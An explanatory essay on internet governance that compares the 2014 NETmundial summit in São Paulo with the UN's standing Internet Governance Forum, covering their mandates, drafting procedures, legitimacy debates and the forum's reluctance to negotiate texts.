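# Crisis summits and standing UN forums: two ways of governing technology

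## What is the difference between a crisis summit and a standing UN forum?

NETmundial and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) are international meetings about how the internet is run. NETmundial took place in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014 and adopted a written statement of principles, with a plan for further work. The IGF, which the United Nations convenes, has met every year since 2006 and has never adopted a negotiated text. Both let companies, engineers, academics and campaigners take part alongside governments, and both dealt with much the same questions, so they allow a fairly clean comparison between a crisis summit and a standing forum.

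NETmundial was an ad hoc summit, a high-level meeting that a willing host calls for a particular purpose and that no treaty, charter or UN resolution requires anyone to hold again. "Crisis summit" is the everyday name for such a meeting when some alarm has prompted it. The IGF is a standing forum, a body with a continuing mandate that meets on a schedule whether or not there is a crisis. Both kinds need a convenor, the government or organisation that calls the meeting, sets its agenda and chooses the drafting method. Brazil convened NETmundial, and the UN Secretary-General convenes the IGF.

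NETmundial (2014) had 1,480 participants from 97 countries, including those who joined remotely. The IGF is larger and meets every year. Its brochure (Internet Governance Forum, 2025) lists twenty annual meetings, the latest in Lillestrøm, Norway, in June 2025, with more than 9,000 people on site or online. The next opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026* page. NETmundial+10 (2024) met in São Paulo ten years after the original and issued its own statement, but nothing had required anyone to hold it, and two meetings a decade apart do not make a regular schedule.

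### Who should decide about the internet?

The narrowest part of internet governance is the technical work of keeping the master records that tie domain names to the right machines. Without them, two people typing the same name could end up in different places. ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers), a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates that work. Internet governance also covers spam, cybercrime, privacy and the price of a connection in a poor country. The usual definition comes from the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), in which governments described internet governance as the shared principles, rules, procedures and programmes that shape the internet's evolution and use. Under this definition, governments, the private sector and civil society develop and apply these "in their respective roles",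 and most of the dispute is over that phrase.

The UN held the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in two phases, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005, and has reviewed it every ten years since. In Geneva, governments struggled to define internet governance or to say who should do what, so the Secretary-General set up a working group, whose report supplied the definition above. In Tunis, governments left the existing arrangements in place, asked the Secretary-General to convene the IGF as a new place for discussion, and put off the question of who should have final authority.

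That question had two rival answers, multilateral and multistakeholder governance. In a multilateral arrangement, governments decide, each with an equal formal say. The standard example is the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote. In a multistakeholder arrangement, governments decide or discuss matters together with companies, civil society, engineers and academics, as they did at NETmundial. In *World internet cup in Brazil*, the journalist Ermert (2014) described a long queue of representatives from companies including Microsoft, AT&T and Cisco, who argued in open session against writing net neutrality (the rule that networks treat all traffic alike) into the statement.

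Governments on the multilateral side had a real grievance, because only the United States had a supervisory role over the domain name system, through its links with ICANN. They could also point out that states, unlike companies or campaign groups, are legally responsible for protecting their citizens' rights. The United States, Europe, most of the private sector and much of civil society opposed them. These opponents argued that engineers and private bodies had built working arrangements before WSIS began, and that a UN process might hand control of communications to governments that wanted control for its own sake.

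The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group that called in 2025 for an end to WSIS, says the process began as a hostile reaction by states to governance without them. This account is partisan, but the wording agreed in Tunis supports the group's further point that diplomats hid the conflict without resolving it. Under one paragraph, policy authority is "the sovereign right of States". Under another, the private sector has the lead in day-to-day operations. Under a third, governments are to carry out their roles on an equal footing through "enhanced cooperation", which still has no agreed definition. The IGF itself was to be both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder", as well as "democratic and transparent".

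The question is still unsettled after twenty years. In their statement, the participants in NETmundial (2014) called for a flexible reading of the respective roles and left the meaning of "equal footing" for later discussion. States returned to the older formula of "respective roles and responsibilities" in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which closed the twenty-year review of WSIS.

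The alarm that led to NETmundial began in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed mass surveillance by American and allied intelligence services. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose office was among the targets, protested at the UN that September. On 8 October she met Fadi Chehadé, the head of ICANN, in Brasília, and the idea for the São Paulo meeting came out of that conversation.

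Rousseff's speeches show how loaded the terms "multilateral" and "multistakeholder" were. In the UN speech, *Statement by H. E. Dilma Rousseff*, Rousseff (2013) promised proposals for a "civilian multilateral framework" for the internet. Within two days, in a message to an ICANN mailing list titled *Dilma Rouseff speech at the United Nations General Assembly*, Samuels (2013) read "multilateral" as shorthand for a treaty organisation. Rousseff had softened her line by the following April. In *Opening Speech at 2014 NETmundial*, Rousseff (2014) backed a model that was both "multisectoral" (the Brazilian word for multistakeholder) and multilateral, and saw no opposition between the two.

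### What does a meeting leave behind?

A mandate is the written authority that sets out what a body may do and for how long. The IGF's mandate is a paragraph of the Tunis Agenda. It first ran for five years. The General Assembly renewed it for five more years in 2010 and for another ten in 2015, then made the forum permanent in December 2025. NETmundial had no such mandate and met at Brazil's invitation.

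An outcome document is a text that a meeting adopts in its own name. One example is the NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement. Its preamble describes it as a "non-binding outcome", so a government or company can ignore it without breaking the law. Nearly all the documents relevant to this comparison are also non-binding, including General Assembly resolutions on the internet.

A chairs' summary has weaker standing. The chairs issue it as an account of the meeting, and no participant has negotiated or adopted it. A campaigner can hold a government to an outcome document that the government accepted, but not to a summary that no participant agreed to. The IGF's annual "Messages" have the same status, although they draw on material from workshop organisers rather than chairs. *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026), a paper by two people who work on the forum's strategy, describes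 them as extracts selected overnight from what the organisers send in.

"Adopted" implies different levels of agreement in the General Assembly and at NETmundial. According to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* page, the General Assembly adopted the 2025 document by consensus, which in UN practice means that no state called for a vote. NETmundial used rough consensus, a looser method that internet engineers have long used to set technical standards. The chair hears objections and declares agreement when few remain, without unanimity or a vote.

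Observers disagreed about whether NETmundial had reached even rough consensus. Ermert reported that Cuba, India and Russia openly filed objections, and that civil society groups read out their own dissent because they found the text too timid on surveillance and net neutrality. Intellectual Property Watch's *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than Rough Consensus* (2014) judged that it had not. The European Commission's *Global conference delivers momentum for reform of how internet is run* (2014) welcomed a declaration "adopted by acclamation". These accounts can be reconciled, since acclamation describes only the mood of a hall. Three governments are few among 97 countries, but one of them was India, and rough consensus has no rule for how much weight to give an objection from a state of more than a billion people, so the chair has to judge. NETmundial "adopted" its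 statement only in the sense that its chair declared the text approved over recorded objections.

### Legitimacy and capture

None of these meetings can compel anybody, so what they produce matters only as far as others accept it as worth following. Political scientists call the ground for such acceptance legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, a claim to authority based on who was represented, from output legitimacy, a claim based on results.

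Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, objected that this leaves out the "black box" between the two, where governing happens. Schmidt called the missing kind throughput legitimacy and judged it by criteria such as accountability, transparency and openness to those with an interest. A plainer name is process legitimacy, a claim to authority that rests on clear, open and evenly applied rules. The term throughput was not new; *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt, 2019) cites uses going back to 2000.

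Complaints about NETmundial fit these categories fairly well. Russia's delegate objected to how the organisers had picked the committee that finished the text, which is a complaint about input because it concerns whom the drafters represented. The same delegate complained that nobody could tell why some positions had been included and others had not, which is a complaint about process. Output depends on what governments, companies and institutions did after a meeting because of what was agreed there, so a text applauded in the hall can still fail completely on output.

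Schmidt's scheme is harder to apply outside the European Union. The Union has voters and an elected parliament, so "participation by the people", as Schmidt describes the input side, has a definite meaning there. An internet conference has no electorate, and its participants speak for a government, a firm, a campaign group or themselves. No one can say exactly how many people each represents. Input legitimacy is therefore harder to measure, which makes it tempting to rely on good procedure instead. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, warns that process is indispensable but cannot replace input or output legitimacy. This warning applies to NETmundial because its admirers emphasize its process. Ermert quotes one of them, the internet governance specialist Jeremy Malcolm, who said the meeting's most important outcome "wasn't in the text". He meant that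 anyone could watch the drafting.

People who lose out in these meetings tend to allege capture, a term that needs a narrow definition if it is not to cover every result somebody dislikes. Here it means that one party controls a meeting's agenda, membership or text for its own ends, beyond the power the announced rules give it. At NETmundial, France and representatives of 21st Century Fox and the Motion Picture Association pressed for wording that protected intellectual property, and Ermert counts the result as a win for the lobby. Free-software activists had good reason to be angry about the result, but on this evidence it was lobbying rather than capture, because the winning side argued openly under rules that let anyone do the same. If the film companies had secured the same sentence by talking privately to the drafters after the sessions closed, that would have been capture. A host who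 sets the agenda openly because the rules assign it that job is not capturing the meeting either, however much it shapes the outcome.

### Does permanence explain the missing text?

Whether a body is ad hoc or standing is a separate choice from whether it adopts a text, and real bodies exist in all four combinations. It is therefore wrong, or at least far too hasty, to conclude from NETmundial and the IGF that temporary meetings write texts and permanent ones only talk.

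| | Adopts a text | Adopts no text |
|---|---|---|
| **Ad hoc** | NETmundial, 2014: a two-day meeting that adopted a statement | Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation, 2016–2018: a temporary UN group that ended without agreed recommendations |
| **Standing** | UN General Assembly: meets every year and adopts resolutions, among them the WSIS review of December 2025 | Internet Governance Forum: has met every year since 2006 and negotiates nothing |

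The working group fits the table least well. It was not a summit, since a General Assembly resolution had called for it. It also differed from the IGF, which does not try to agree on a text, because it tried and failed. Its job was to recommend ways to put the Tunis phrase "enhanced cooperation" into practice, but the Internet Governance Project records a series of meetings that led to no substantive action. It belongs in the table because it had a limited life and a drafting task, which, according to the easy lesson, should have been enough to produce an agreed text.

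The IGF's own history also counts against the lesson. The forum was not permanent for its first nineteen years, and the General Assembly could have let its mandates lapse. It adopted no text in that time, although its mandate allows it to make recommendations "where appropriate". Cassa and Esterhuysen, writing four months after the forum became permanent, treat its non-negotiating character as something supporters must defend separately, and they expect pressure on it. At the webinar behind their paper, Jordan Carter of Australia's domain name body proposed an opt-in process for recommendations on one or two topics a year, which permanence would not prevent.

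The presence of companies and campaigners also doesn't determine whether a meeting produces a text. NETmundial and the IGF are both multistakeholder, but they are in opposite corners of the table.

Four examples show only that each combination is possible. A standing schedule may still tend to reduce the pressure to agree, because anyone who dislikes a draft can wait for next year. Rousseff seems to have thought this too, and told the delegates in São Paulo that the meeting should bring "a much needed sense of urgency" to discussions already under way elsewhere. But a standing body can set itself a deadline. The General Assembly fixed 2025 for its review of WSIS ten years in advance, and its members agreed the text on 17 December of that year.

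## How did NETmundial agree a text in under seven months?

NETmundial's organisers had 197 days from Rousseff's announcement on 9 October 2013 to the closing session on 24 April 2014. They spent more than half of that time deciding who would run the meeting and how. The committee that wrote the statement was not due to meet until 27 January, which left it 87 days.

### From an announcement to a set of committees

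Rousseff announced the summit after talking with Chehadé. *Brazil to host Internet governance summit next year* (2013) reported that she promised an "international summit of governments, industry, civil society and academia" for the following April. She left open who would organise it and what it could decide.

Less than two weeks later the IGF opened in Bali, and most of the people who wanted answers were already booked to attend. *Extracting lessons from NETmundial* (Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt, 2016) reports that Brazil sent a large, senior delegation, and that its officials and Chehadé spent much of the week in consultations about the new meeting. This is the fullest account of the procedure, though an insider's, since Esterhuysen had chaired one of the working sessions in São Paulo. But by the end of the week the two founders were describing the event differently. Digital News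 Asia's *Brazil Summit heralds major Internet governance reforms* noted that Brazil called it a "summit" and Chehadé a "meeting" or "conference". In a briefing that NETmundial (2014) transcribed, Zahid Jamil, who later represented business on the drafting committee, recalled scepticism among companies and conflicting facts in Bali. He said that more businesses joined once ICANN's next meeting had made things clearer.

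1net, a coalition that gave companies, engineers, academics and campaigners a common channel for choosing their representatives, was also launched in Bali. NETmundial therefore got its first round of consultation and one of its two organising partners at an annual meeting of the IGF. Without the IGF, Brazil would have had to gather the same people itself or consult them by email.

In November three Brazilian ministers named the city and the dates, according to a government release that Nurani forwarded to a mailing list (*São Paulo will host international conference on Internet governance*, 2013). Eight days later, CGI.br's *Announcement of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee about the Global Multistakeholder Meeting* (2013) confirmed that the committee would organise the event with international partners. CGI.br is Brazil's multistakeholder body for internet policy, with government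 and non-government members, and it already had offices, staff and money. It shared the costs with ICANN and the other technical organisations.

ICANN published the structure in January in *The Global Multistakeholder Meeting on the Future of Internet Governance, São Paulo* (2014). Virgílio Almeida, head of CGI.br and a secretary in Brazil's science ministry, would chair the meeting. Three of the committees mattered for the text.

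| Committee | Members | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Multistakeholder Committee | 19 people: eight CGI.br appointees, eight 1net nominees, one UN official, and two late additions from Egypt's government and the European Commission | Set the agenda and format, managed registration, wrote the draft |
| High-Level Multistakeholder Committee | 27 people: Brazil's communications minister as chair, twelve ministerial-level representatives, twelve 1net nominees, two senior UN officials | Gave political backing, commented on the draft, reviewed the final text |
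| Council of Governmental Advisors | Any government that wished to join, with China, Portugal and Australia as co-chairs and Brazil's foreign ministry as coordinator | Passed on governments' proposals; met in São Paulo the day before the conference |

A fourth committee handled logistics, and the only full-time staff were a five-person secretariat. Almeida also had a board of co-chairs, one each from business, civil society, academia and the technical community. The board reviewed the executive committee's decisions. But Raúl Echeberría, who co-chaired the executive committee for the technical community, told the audience that the board had no influence on the drafting.

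In UN practice, governments usually write the text and everyone else comments. NETmundial's drafting committee started with only two government members, both Brazilian. The organisers later added members from the Egyptian government and the European Commission, but Brown and colleagues found no clear justification for that choice. Most governments could take part only through the advisory council, which drafted nothing. A group of nineteen can write a text in a few weeks, which the delegates of 97 countries could not have done, but this arrangement left nearly every government out of the group that shaped the first version.

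### Writing the draft

From 14 February to 8 March the organisers took submissions through a web form. They received 188 from 46 countries, of which 65 were on principles, 69 on the roadmap and 54 on both. A quarter came from the United States (31) and Brazil (16).

The executive committee's co-chairs chose to draft the text from scratch instead of starting from an existing preliminary document. Echeberría called this the tougher option. The volume of submissions was larger than the members had expected, so they then split into two groups, one for the principles and one for the roadmap, because they saw no other way to finish in time. The committee met eight times, always with some members joining by video. Echeberría said the meetings and calls took more than 80 hours in total, not counting email.

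The committee used two informal tests to decide what to include. The first was how many submissions had raised an issue. The second was whether the committee could agree on a paragraph and reasonably expect the 800 people in the hall to agree as well. This was a sensible way to write a text that had to pass in two days, but it favoured popular subjects over well-argued unpopular ones and filtered out much disagreement before anyone had argued about it in public. The committee never published the tests, so a contributor whose point had been dropped could not tell whether too few others had mentioned it or whether the drafters had expected objections.

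On 3 April the draft went to the high-level committee. Its members replied individually without discussing the text together, so the drafters had to guess how much support each suggestion had. They took two days to revise the draft. Meanwhile, copies of the earlier version appeared on unofficial websites.

NETmundial had promised the public a draft on 11 April. Comments opened on the 15th and closed on the 21st. Echeberría told the hall that the draft had been online for two weeks, double the period the organisers recorded. During the seven-day comment period, 280 contributors left 1,370 comments: 832 on the principles, 498 on the roadmap and 40 on the introduction. Contributors could attach a comment to a particular passage, and nobody checked their identities.

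The secretariat picked out the comments that gave at least a line of argument for the change they proposed. It published a summary on 22 April, the day before the conference, which left the committee one day to take in the comments. Reading the full set would take nearly 23 hours at one comment a minute. Echeberría assured the conference that the committee had read every comment carefully, and members could have read many as they came in, but they must have relied heavily on the summary. There was no time to produce a second draft, so the April text went to the conference unchanged, and the drafters dealt with the online and spoken comments together during breaks in the conference.

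### Two days in one hall

The organisers received 869 expressions of interest, more than the venue could take, and they limited organisations to five people each and governments to two or three. NETmundial counted 1,229 participants from 97 countries. An eyewitness account, Mondaq's *Domain Dispatches* (2014), put the number in the hall on the first day at around 800, so the participants cannot all have been there at once.

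The same account describes the first morning as "a parade of speeches from dignitaries". After lunch the organisers spent another hour explaining the procedure. The second afternoon went to panels and the closing session. NETmundial's *Agenda* lists four two-hour sessions on the text, two on principles and two on the roadmap. No sessions ran in parallel, so everyone discussed the same document.

Four colour-coded microphones stood in the aisles, one for governments and international organisations, one for business, one for civil society, and one for engineers and academics. The chair took a speaker from each in turn and then two contributions from people following online. Each had two minutes, with a timer on display, and nobody was to speak twice. Jeanette Hofmann, the Berlin academic who explained the rules, expected about 40 interventions in a session, which comes to about 160 over the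 conference.

In most UN meetings governments speak first and for longer, so it was a novelty for a minister to queue for the same two minutes as a campaigner. The system also helped with speed, because the organisers knew in advance how much talk to expect and no delegation could use up the afternoon. Even so, there was not enough time. At the start of the second morning, in NETmundial's *Working Session 3* (2014), nine speakers from the day before were still waiting in the governments' queue alone. Towards the end the chairs cut the limit to less than two minutes.

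People who could not travel could take part from 33 remote hubs in 30 cities across 23 countries. Ten were official hubs with a video link and interpretation, and the rest could send in text.

After the first day's sessions, the chairs met with five advisers for each half of the document to revise the text. These advisers were "to large extent responsible for putting the document together", as a chair said in NETmundial's *Principles Part 1* (2014), so the people judging objections to the text had largely written it. Anyone could watch in silence as the drafters made each change on a screen. Hofmann stressed that the meeting was open for transparency, not for participation.

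The drafters did not keep strictly to this. One adviser began consulting observers from his own constituency, and the group's chairs responded by letting the drafters consult observers from the other constituencies too. Some participants saw this as a correction, while others thought it gave access to whoever happened to be standing nearby. People at the hubs had no access to the drafting, and the drafting room had no interpreters.

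The rule that did most to limit the work was that the drafters would modify the text but not add anything wholly new. Hofmann told the hall that 800 people could not go through another round of consensus-building in the time they had. The first night still ran late, and the next morning the chair joked about advisers who had not yet got out of bed.

On the second day, the high-level committee reviewed the draft and changed several passages. The organisers had planned to publish the final text by 16:30, but NETmundial's file is timestamped 19:31, and Ermert reports that they presented it at about 21:15.

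Two members of the organising committees then read the whole document aloud, with the words on a screen. NETmundial's *Closing Session* (2014) records that Almeida next proposed that the hall accept the statement by acclamation, and the audience stood and cheered. He gave the floor to the objectors only after that.

The statement has two parts, a list of principles and a roadmap. The principles begin with human rights, which hold online as they do offline and include freedom of expression, freedom of association, privacy and access to information. They also cover limits on the liability of intermediaries (the companies that carry or host other people's material), an unfragmented network, security, open standards, and rules for internet governance, such as transparency and openness to anyone affected. In the roadmap, participants asked for a stronger IGF, with steadier funding and a mandate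 longer than five years. They wanted the United States to complete its planned withdrawal from supervising the domain name system by September 2015, ICANN to become more international, and countries to set up their own multistakeholder bodies. On mass surveillance, they called for a review of existing laws and practices and for more dialogue. They left four subjects for later discussion: the respective roles of governments and others, jurisdiction, ways of measuring whether anyone applies the principles, and net neutrality.

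### What made it fast, and what each shortcut cost

Jamil said the organisers had squeezed a process that normally takes a year into a few months. Six features of its design made this possible.

In January, the organisers fixed an agenda of two items, principles and a roadmap. Janis Karklins, the Latvian ambassador who chaired the roadmap sessions, gave this as a main difference from the IGF, which covers whatever its participants bring. Having only two items let the executive committee set up two drafting groups and the conference hold two sessions on each item. The drawback was that surveillance, the subject that had caused the alarm, did not get its own item. It was covered in one paragraph under privacy and another in the roadmap, where it competed for time with ICANN's structure and the IGF's funding.

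Having a draft before the meeting saved the most time in the hall, because participants did not have to begin by deciding what to discuss. The drafters saved more time by building on old agreements. Benedicto Fonseca Filho, a Brazilian diplomat on the committee, told the hall that the Tunis Agenda was their framework, that they were "not inventing something new", and that he wanted to hear from anyone who found a contradiction. The drawback was that a small group settled the structure and most of the wording, and anyone who had missed the February consultation could only amend the draft. Almost half of those who answered Brown and colleagues' survey did not know who had written the first draft.

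Because the text was non-binding, governments did not need the legal review that a treaty would have required, and companies risked no new duties. Ermert compares the process with treaty talks and calls the result speedy. Company representatives still queued to oppose net neutrality, evidently because they thought others would quote the text later. But a non-binding text cannot compel those who accept it to act. The statement's closing section only "encouraged" organisations to take the outcomes into account, and it named nobody who had to carry out the roadmap.

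Rough consensus meant that no single government could block the statement. This feature would probably have been the hardest for a UN negotiation to copy. The organisers could use it because they had inherited no rules of procedure, but that also left them without a settled rule for making decisions. Jamil admitted that it had been unclear how decisions would be made until people reached São Paulo. On the last day the campaigner Niels ten Oever, in an interview for Elektor's *Inside NETmundial*, still did not know whether the evening would produce a consensus document, a rough consensus or a chair's summary. Delegates who don't know what kind of document they are negotiating can't judge how hard to resist it, and those who lose can fairly object that nobody told them the terms.

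The deadline forced the drafters to stop, because people had flights home and a president had opened the meeting. It was hardest on governments that need instructions before they can agree to anything. India's delegate said that the revised text, with significant changes, had reached him only "a little while ago", too late to consult New Delhi. The rush also led to a mistake. In the version that the hall heard and gave a standing ovation, the entry on net neutrality consisted of only those two words. The committees had agreed a full explanation of the disagreement to go with it, but the secretariat ran out of time to include it and added it the next day as an "editorial correction". Nobody seems to have acted in bad faith.

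Finally, Brazil was able to close the debate. Its communications minister chaired the high-level committee, CGI.br ran the secretariat and had appointed eight of the nineteen drafters, and a Brazilian official, Almeida, presided over the last session. He could put the statement to the hall without calling a vote or first hearing the objections. A chair who answers to all of a forum's members could hardly have done so. But this meant that acceptance of the result depended on trust in the host, and Brown and colleagues concluded that the sparse rules had left Brazil with much of the power to steer the process.

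These six features did not matter equally. The UN's Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation also had a narrow agenda, a deadline and a non-binding text, but it did not reach agreement. This suggests that NETmundial succeeded more because of its advance draft and a chair who could declare agreement over objections. The comparison is only one case, and slightly unfair, because the working group had to settle a question that NETmundial's participants postponed.

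## Why does the Internet Governance Forum not negotiate texts?

The IGF could negotiate a text if enough of its participants wanted one. The governments that created it ruled out binding decisions but allowed recommendations, and the forum has made none in twenty years. The reasons are partly legal, but the main one is established practice, which has committed defenders.

### What the mandate allows

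Governments wrote the Forum's mandate quickly. At the World Summit on the Information Society (2005), a drafting subcommittee under the Pakistani ambassador Masood Khan met seven times in full session between 13 and 15 November. Nine delegations and regional groups had sent proposals for one section alone. Two paragraphs of the resulting Tunis Agenda matter most to why the Forum does not negotiate texts.

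Paragraph 72 gives the forum twelve tasks, most of them described with mild verbs such as discuss, facilitate, advise and publish. Item (g) is a stronger task, which is to identify emerging issues, bring them to the attention of the relevant bodies and the public, "and, where appropriate, make recommendations". The World Summit on the Information Society limited the forum's role in paragraph 77. The IGF has "no oversight function", does not replace any existing institution, takes no part in the technical running of the internet, and is a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process".

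Paragraph 77 does not contradict item (g), because a recommendation binds nobody. A non-binding text can also be negotiated. NETmundial's statement was non-binding, and its drafters were still changing it on the last day. The mandate does rule out a treaty or an order to ICANN, but the forum could lawfully have issued a two-page recommendation on spam in any year since 2006.

But the mandate does not specify who judges when a recommendation is appropriate, who drafts it or who has to agree. In most UN bodies the member states would decide. *IGF Delegation Readings* (2021), a set of background notes, points out that the IGF has no members. Anyone may attend, so a chair who wanted to declare consensus would not know whose agreement to count. Brazil overcame the same difficulty in São Paulo because most people in the hall trusted its chair for one evening, but a forum that meets every year would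 need a rule that people had accepted in advance.

### A job that governments gave to another process

The Tunis Agenda left discussion to the IGF, which was to begin in 2006, and assigned the writing of principles to a separate process called "enhanced cooperation". This process was meant for governments that wanted more than discussion. Paragraph 69 provided for them to act on an equal footing but left the term undefined. Under paragraph 70, the process should include developing "globally-applicable principles on public policy issues" connected with critical internet resources. The Secretary-General was to start it by the end of March 2006, and the organisations concerned were to report on their performance every year.

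Under that division, anyone who wanted the IGF to negotiate principles was asking it to take over work already assigned elsewhere. But the work was never done there. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review by DENIC, the registry for German domain names, notes that several governments argued repeatedly after 2005 for an intergovernmental internet organisation with a negotiating mandate, but failed each time.

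The Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation, which met under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development from 2016 to 2018, tried to negotiate recommendations but agreed on none. The Internet Governance Project argues that the task was hopeless because the Tunis text assigned public policy to governments and operations to everyone else, and nobody can separate the two in practice. Private and technical bodies already make public policy when they run the domain name system or decide which posts to take down. The argument is convincing, since a rule about who may register a domain name is both technical and political. But governments also disagreed about who should be in charge, and clearer categories would not have settled that.

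In December 2025 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed the Tunis provisions on enhanced cooperation. In the next paragraph it recalled the group's work and its task of developing recommendations, but didn't mention that none had followed. The process is therefore still open after 21 years, with no deadline for producing anything.

### How the forum works

The IGF's bodies suit discussion much better than drafting texts. Its main committee is the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), whose 40 members come from governments, companies, civil society, universities and the technical community. The Secretary-General appoints them and replaces a third each year. The MAG advises on the programme but has no authority to speak for the participants on policy.

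Outsiders propose and run the workshops that fill much of the annual meeting. The IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026) counts more than 260 sessions over the five days in Lillestrøm. Nobody can attend them all, so by the end of an IGF the participants have not all heard the same arguments and could not fairly approve a common text. At NETmundial, everyone could attend all four working sessions, which were on the same document. Since 2017 the IGF Secretariat has published "Messages" extracted from individual sessions instead of a common text.

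Other work goes on between the annual meetings:

| Part of the IGF | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice forums | Volunteers, on topics that the MAG selects, usually each year | Collect experience on a practical problem, such as spam or local content |
| Policy networks | Experts and practitioners, under the MAG's guidance | Study a broad issue, such as artificial intelligence or the fragmentation of the internet |
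| Dynamic coalitions | Self-organised groups, 32 of them in February 2026 | Work for several years on a cause of their own choosing, such as child safety or access for disabled people |
| National, regional and youth forums | Independent local organisers, in more than 170 places or groups | Hold their own meetings under the IGF's general principles |

A coalition or network can write down what it thinks governments should do, but the result belongs to that group, not the forum. This evidently confuses readers. In April 2026 the UN gathered experts in New York to discuss the IGF's future, and the meeting report from the Internet Governance Forum (2026) calls for a clearer distinction between the secretariat's outputs and the community's, with guidance on who may use the UN emblem.

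The Forum relies on voluntary funding. The host country pays for the annual meeting, and a trust fund managed by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs covers the secretariat, fellowships and some travel. According to the United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026), donors gave $2.42 million in 2025 and the fund spent $1.90 million, including $1.17 million on staff and about $219,000 that went to the UN for overheads. At the end of the year the fund had about $3.2 million available, enough for some twenty months at the same rate of spending.

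The forum is not about to run out of money, although its donors can stop giving at any time. Lack of money also doesn't explain why it doesn't negotiate texts, since NETmundial supported a negotiation with a full-time secretariat of five people.

### An output that reached the General Assembly

In describing its impact, the Internet Governance Forum says it has shaped decisions throughout the world but does not name one. Its best-known attempt at usable advice was a 2015–2018 project on policy options for "Connecting and Enabling the Next Billion(s)". In its account of that project, the forum does not name a government or UN body that took up any of the options.

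A case from 2025 is easier to trace. Participants at the IGF in Lillestrøm, Norway, that June held sessions on the coming WSIS review, and the secretariat gathered the session reports and Messages into one package. The UN ambassadors of Albania and Kenya, who were leading the review, also set up an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board. Its members were non-government members of the MAG and of the Leadership Panel, a smaller group of prominent people that the Secretary-General had added to the IGF in 2022. The board summarized comments from companies, campaigners, engineers and academics and passed them to the negotiations. In December the UN General Assembly listed "the outcomes of the Internet Governance Forum held in Norway" among the material its own text built on.

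This gives a meeting that negotiates nothing a way to influence a text that governments negotiate, but the evidence that it did so is thin. The same preamble also credits a UNESCO consultation, a report from the science and technology commission and several other events, and being listed there does not prove that any of them changed the text. The IGF was also more likely to have influence on this subject than on most, because the review would decide its own future and its regular participants had strong reason to push. The sounding board probably had more effect than the Messages, since its members could answer questions during the drafting.

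### The dispute over having no text

Defenders of this practice say that people speak more freely when they are not negotiating a text. In a negotiation, an official needs instructions from the capital, and a company has to consider who might quote the wording later. *IGF Delegation Readings* argues that people at the IGF can raise a subject without fearing a decision against their interests, and that this helps prepare for decisions made in other bodies. For example, a regulator can admit in a workshop that a law is working badly, which would be foolish in a negotiation over whether other countries should copy it.

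NETmundial's experience supports this. The companies that queued to speak about net neutrality and the Indian delegate who lacked instructions behaved like negotiators, although the text had no legal force.

In June 2026 the MAG discussed Kenya's proposed theme for the next meeting, "Governing the Future of Intelligence". DENIC reports that some members thought "governing" was too close to "government", and others worried that "intelligence" would bring spy agencies to mind. If members of a committee with largely shared aims raise political objections to a five-word title, agreeing on a recommendation about surveillance would be far harder. The members did, however, agree on an alternative before the three-day meeting ended.

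The practice has support well beyond the MAG. In *Shaping the Future of the IGF*, a July 2026 CircleID article, Cassa and Esterhuysen want more timely outputs and closer links with decision-makers, but would keep the forum's "non-negotiating character". The experts in New York also asked for "more actionable and policy-relevant outputs", provided the forum remained non-negotiating.

Critics object that talk without a decision gives busy people little reason to come. Total attendance is healthy, and the doubts are about who attends. When planning the 2025 meeting, the IGF Secretariat listed the private sector and parliaments among the groups that had not taken part enough. The Internet Governance Project reports that supporters of a permanent IGF hoped it would attract more governments, and that large technology companies would then come to get access to them. The Project gives no attendance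 figures, but this hope makes sense only if too few governments and large technology companies were coming.

*Shaping What Comes Next* (2026), the Social Web Foundation's account of the New York meeting, says the forum's supporters can now stop trying to prove that dialogue matters and start showing what it can deliver. The foundation wants civil society groups to do some of their work inside the IGF instead of using the annual meeting to promote that work. In *Share Your Thoughts* (2025), a message to an ICANN mailing list during the 2025 review, Nick Ashton-Hart conceded that some people doubted the IGF because it stood in the way of political plans to control the internet, but said this did not explain all the doubters. Ashton-Hart suggested asking the rest what would make the forum more valuable to them "other than making it a negotiating forum".

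That last phrase shows why the argument has moved so little. These critics want results but are not asking for negotiation. The governments that have pressed for negotiation usually wanted an intergovernmental body as well, so the forum's supporters tend to see any proposal for agreed texts as a step towards government control. The suspicion has a basis in the history of enhanced cooperation, but it also keeps modest ideas that have nothing to do with state control from being considered.

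Jordan Carter has proposed opt-in recommendations on one or two topics a year, which would be a modest change. Participants who did not want to be associated with a text could stay out of it, and the workshops could carry on as before. However, a recommendation joined only by the willing would carry less weight with everyone else, and participants might save their best people for negotiating the text. Neither drawback seems fatal, and a trial on a single topic would show more than further argument. Neither side can measure the IGF's effect well at present, and in 2026 the New York experts were still recommending that it develop "clear metrics and indicators" for this.

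### From a five-year trial to a permanent forum

For most of its life, the IGF's mandate had an expiry date. Under paragraph 76 of the Tunis Agenda, the Secretary-General was to consult participants within five years on whether the forum should continue, and to advise the UN's members. The renewals of 2010 and 2015 each set a new deadline. These deadlines may have made the forum cautious about negotiating recommendations, which would have disappointed some governments with a say in the next renewal.

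The 2025 review removed the deadline after a difficult negotiation. Afnic, the registry for French domain names, describes objections to several dozen paragraphs, then similar trouble over a fourth draft, intended as a compromise, a few days before the talks ended. The President of the General Assembly had to intervene. Disagreements remained when the Assembly adopted the text on 17 December.

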